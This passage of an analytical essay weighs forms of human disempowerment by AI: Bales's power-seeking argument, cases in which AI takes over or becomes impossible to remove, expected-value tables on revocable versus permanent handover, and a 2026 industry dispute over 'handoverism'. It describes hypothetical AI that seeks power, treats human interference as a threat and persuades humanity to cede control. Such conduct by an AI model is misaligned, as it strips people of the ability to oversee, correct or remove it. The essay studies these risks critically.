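How much power an AI system would seek depends on what it is trying to achieve. Bales compares a trading system that has to say within a minute whether to buy a share with one that has to make as much money as possible, for ever. The first system's goal doesn't depend on who runs the world in a hundred years. The second might treat even slight human interference as a threat, and might seek all of civilisation's resources to pursue its goal. Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful, and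 that the case for expecting this is still speculative. He guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably.

He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems seek power and do not care about human flourishing, so his reasoning applies directly only to an AI takeover. He mentions that many systems with modest goals might together incapacitate or disenfranchise people without any of them aiming to, but he sets that possibility aside. Critch and Kulveit fear something close to this. His definitions still fit their scenarios because they describe what people lose, regardless of how.

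### Five hard cases

The distinctions are most useful where "humans have lost control" sounds right but leaves out something important:

| Case | Do institutions need people? | Can people decide? | Does their welfare count? | Bales's forms of disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated forces ignore a general | Not to fight | It depends on whom the forces obey | It depends on whom the forces obey | Possibly domination |
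| A comfortable population votes, but nothing changes | Hardly | No | Yes, so far | Disenfranchisement, if no human decides |
| A few owners keep control | Hardly | Only the owners | It depends on the owners | Domination by the owners |
| A trustworthy AI runs economic policy, and the country can take it back | Less than before | Yes | Yes | None |
| The same AI runs it, and the country cannot take it back | Less than before | Not about the economy | Yes, while the AI remains trustworthy | Domination, on some views; partial disenfranchisement |

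Suppose a general orders automated forces to halt and they keep advancing. If they are obeying a parliament that dismissed the general an hour ago, democratic control is working. If they are obeying a colonel who bribed the programmers, this is a coup, and humans are still in charge. An AI takeover has begun only if they are obeying no one. If the general had instead ordered them to fire on a crowd, the crowd would be better off because they disobeyed. Bales similarly says that a cruel dictator losing control of society is different from a democracy losing it.

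In the *comfortable population* case, people have good homes and excellent medical care, and they aren't incapacitated because they can still build worthwhile lives. They hold elections, but AI systems run everything and the results make no difference. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October 2026, counts this as an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent. It distinguishes how much influence people have now, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the probability that they will keep their influence or get it back.

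A country's present influence can differ greatly from its chance of having influence later, as two examples with made-up values show. A country under foreign occupation might have an influence of only 0.1 but an 80% chance of recovering it, because an allied army is on its way. A free country might score 0.9 today but have only a 30% chance of keeping its influence, because it is letting go of everyone who could run it without AI. An observer who looked only at present influence would worry about the occupied country, even though the free one is more likely to end up without influence. Neither loss is permanent yet, since even a very low chance of recovery is only a forecast. To show that the free country's loss is permanent, someone would have to explain why no realistic way of regaining influence remains, and one election without effect would not be enough to show that.

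*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that a single score doesn't show how influence is divided among people, which is the central issue in the case of the *few owners*. Bales counts even "the dictatorial whims of a single human" as human influence over civilisation. So if ten people owned all the AI and decided everything, humanity would not be disenfranchised on his definition, although nearly everyone alive would have lost their say. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, thinks fears of killer robots have overshadowed dangers of this kind. The essay explores an unlikely but very bad outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions.

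People without a say might still be better off under human rulers than under indifferent machines. A human can feel pity, and usually has friends and relatives outside the ruling group. But the table of pictures would be misleading without a separate row for power concentration, because "humans stay in control" accurately describes that outcome.

In the fourth case, a *country votes to let an AI system set taxes and public spending*. The system is good at this and does what the citizens would want if they understood the subject. Parliament can take the job back with an ordinary vote, and enough officials still know how to do it. This is much like the basketball coach, and like the way many countries let an independent central bank set interest rates under a law that parliament can change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes that people hand over decisions all the time while keeping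 the ability to change the aims, the rules and who is in charge. People can have meaningful influence without supervising every action.

Now suppose that the country can no longer take the job back, perhaps because the last officials who understood the budget have retired. Nobody notices a difference on the day this happens, because taxes, wages and hospitals are the same as the day before. But the citizens have lost political importance in one area, and with it their protection if the system changes or turns out to be less trustworthy than they thought.

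People disagree about whether this already counts as domination. Bales describes a view, associated with the philosopher Philip Pettit, that the ability to control others illegitimately is enough for domination, even if no one uses it. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still dominated, because the master could stop being kind at any time and the slave could do nothing about it. Someone who cares only about how people's lives actually go would see no loss until the kindness ended.

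### Should people hand over to a trustworthy AI?

In a voluntary handover, humans deliberately give AI systems authority over important matters. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson objects to the assumption that this would be bad. He writes that humans are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an aligned AI could be much better in all these respects. He thinks it could be a "grave mistake" not to hand over control to such a system, and compares human decision-making in that situation to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He also suggests that handing over daily decisions could increase people's effective control, if control means being able to set goals and reliably achieve them.

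His argument depends on strong evidence that the AI is deeply aligned. With that evidence, it is persuasive about the fourth case. A country that was too proud to accept any help of this kind could suffer avoidable recessions, and a world that refused it could suffer avoidable wars. But it doesn't follow that the handover should be permanent. Parents make decisions for a ten-year-old only until the child grows up and takes over, and a court can intervene if the parents are cruel.

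Made-up numbers can illustrate what the ability to take control back might be worth. Suppose the country's future is worth 100 if people run economic policy themselves, 120 if a trustworthy AI runs it, and 0 if an untrustworthy AI runs it and nobody can remove it. Staying able to take over again lowers the value by 5, because the country has to train officials and rehearse. If people find out that the AI is untrustworthy and remove it, they go back to running policy themselves, but the damage it has done lowers the value by another 10.

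| | The AI is trustworthy | The AI is untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| People keep economic policy | 100 | 100 |
| They hand it over but can take it back | 115 | 85 |
| They hand it over for good | 120 | 0 |

If the country judges by expected value, a revocable handover is better than none when the AI is more than 50% likely to be trustworthy. A permanent handover is better than none only above 83%, and better than a revocable one only above about 94%.

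Davidson could reply that 100 is too high a value for human government. Suppose it is worth only 60, so that removing a bad AI leaves the country with 45. A permanent handover is then better than no handover if the chance that the AI is trustworthy is above 50%, but it is worse than a revocable handover unless that chance is above 90%. Human incompetence is therefore a strong argument for a handover but only a weak argument for making the handover permanent.

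The calculation assumes that people would always discover an untrustworthy AI in time to use their legal right to take back control. If they did so only half the time, the average result of a revocable handover to a bad system would fall from 85 to 42.5, using the original numbers. Even a revocable handover would then be worthwhile only if the AI were at least 79% likely to be trustworthy.

There are also reasons to want a handover that nobody can undo. Keeping a human alternative ready could become more expensive as AI pulls further ahead, and rivals who didn't keep one would gain an advantage. The power to take back control can also be misused, for example by a president who wants to replace an honest system with an obedient one. And two hostile states might trust a peace agreement only if neither could back out. Davidson notes that strong commitments between states might require giving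 AI full military power, which people would be wary of doing. This last reason is the best, but it does not require giving up human control altogether, since the agreement could let both states end it together.

A permanent decision also binds people who had no part in it. In the discussion of Davidson's post, one participant imagined powerful people accepting a deal in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and then an AI takes over their domain. That would be voluntary for them but not for whoever lived there afterwards. A revocable handover lets later generations decide for themselves.

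Another participant said that some kings and aristocrats gave up powers because writers such as Voltaire had sincerely convinced them to. AI systems that produce most of what people read might likewise convince humanity to step aside. The participant hoped, without being certain, that in a free market of ideas the AI systems would succeed only if stepping aside was right. That hope has too little support. The experiments in which AI was more persuasive than champion debaters did not measure how often it was right.

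### The argument of November 2026

By the autumn of 2026, people at leading AI companies were openly discussing handover. In an October lecture, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, attacked what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI would increasingly control governments and companies. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people shared this view because they thought the outcome was inevitable, not because they thought it was good. In November he published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus*, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI.

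In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI laboratory who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule everyone permanently. This was not the employee's preferred outcome, but they thought it much better than everyone dying. Predicting a handover, preferring it to extinction and recommending it are different positions, and only the last resembles Davidson's. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before writing, so the figure deserves some caution.

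The discussion became a public quarrel on 25 November, when Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). According to people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions, the article reported, some employees agreed that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compared this to self-driving cars, which they said people should let drive once statistics show that the cars are safer. The comparison works for carrying out a decision but not for choosing an aim, since the passenger in a self-driving car still picks the destination.

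Mills also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei said that people would really want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", and that AI systems might one day lead research and give orders to human scientists. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps based on human values. But he also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

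Two rivals had already spoken against handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future". At a conference the same month, as Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported for Newsweek, he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Elon Musk was more fatalistic, repeating his long-held view that superintelligence will make humans "like pet Labradors". (A well-kept Labrador has moral importance to its owner but no political importance at all.)

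Amodei answered on the day the article appeared. He wrote that he did not believe people should surrender free will to AI, and that it was absurd to suggest he did. He argued that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, which would still be wrong even if it made decisions faster.

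He also accused the reporting of confusing AI governing society, which he opposes, with AI completing a particular task from beginning to end. His examples of such tasks include driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He called automating them clearly desirable in many cases, but said it might make sense to slow or stop some uses, such as those that threaten severe job losses or let AI develop more powerful AI with too little supervision. He complained that rival executives repeated slogans about human control and agency without doing anything different in their products.

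Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks, and Williams argued that it was reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supported handover. Most of the remarks Axios quoted fit Amodei's distinction, because they concern particular kinds of work. The economy he described, in which AI distributes resources, is much closer to governing, but he had presented it as one possibility among others, not as a plan.

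His distinction is hard to apply to the country that gives economic policy to an AI, because setting the budget is both a task that a system could complete from beginning to end and a large part of governing. The fourth case differs from the fifth because people can still change the system's aims or replace it. Amodei's reference to democratic processes would allow the fourth case. The fifth is harder, because a country could vote in a fair referendum to hand over economic policy permanently. The decision would be legitimate, but it would end the country's self-determination on economic matters. Wang's and Altman's statements don't settle this either. They reject a handover of society but don't specify how many decisions AI could take over before it amounted to one.

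Delegating individual tasks to AI can also add up to a larger loss of control. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code by September. This is far from a handover of society, but a company that could no longer write its own software would lose one way of going back to working without AI. Castro quotes Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. People might then have no idea when to overrule AI, even if they kept every legal right to do so.

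Critics of handover disagree about whether there is a workable alternative. *All Watched Over* (2026) accepts that AI will become far more intelligent than people, but denies that this forces anyone to accept "AI dictators, benevolent or otherwise", or to leave advanced AI to governments and a few laboratories. It argues that people and legislators can choose how to balance efficiency, safety and individual freedom. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that such a balance would last. As far as he can tell, every alternative to handover is either worse or would fall apart, except not building superintelligent AI.

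His objection also applies to revocable handover, because each country would save money by not maintaining its means of taking back control. A revocable handover would therefore need an agreement that binds the competitors and a way to check that they keep it, as would a decision not to build superintelligence.
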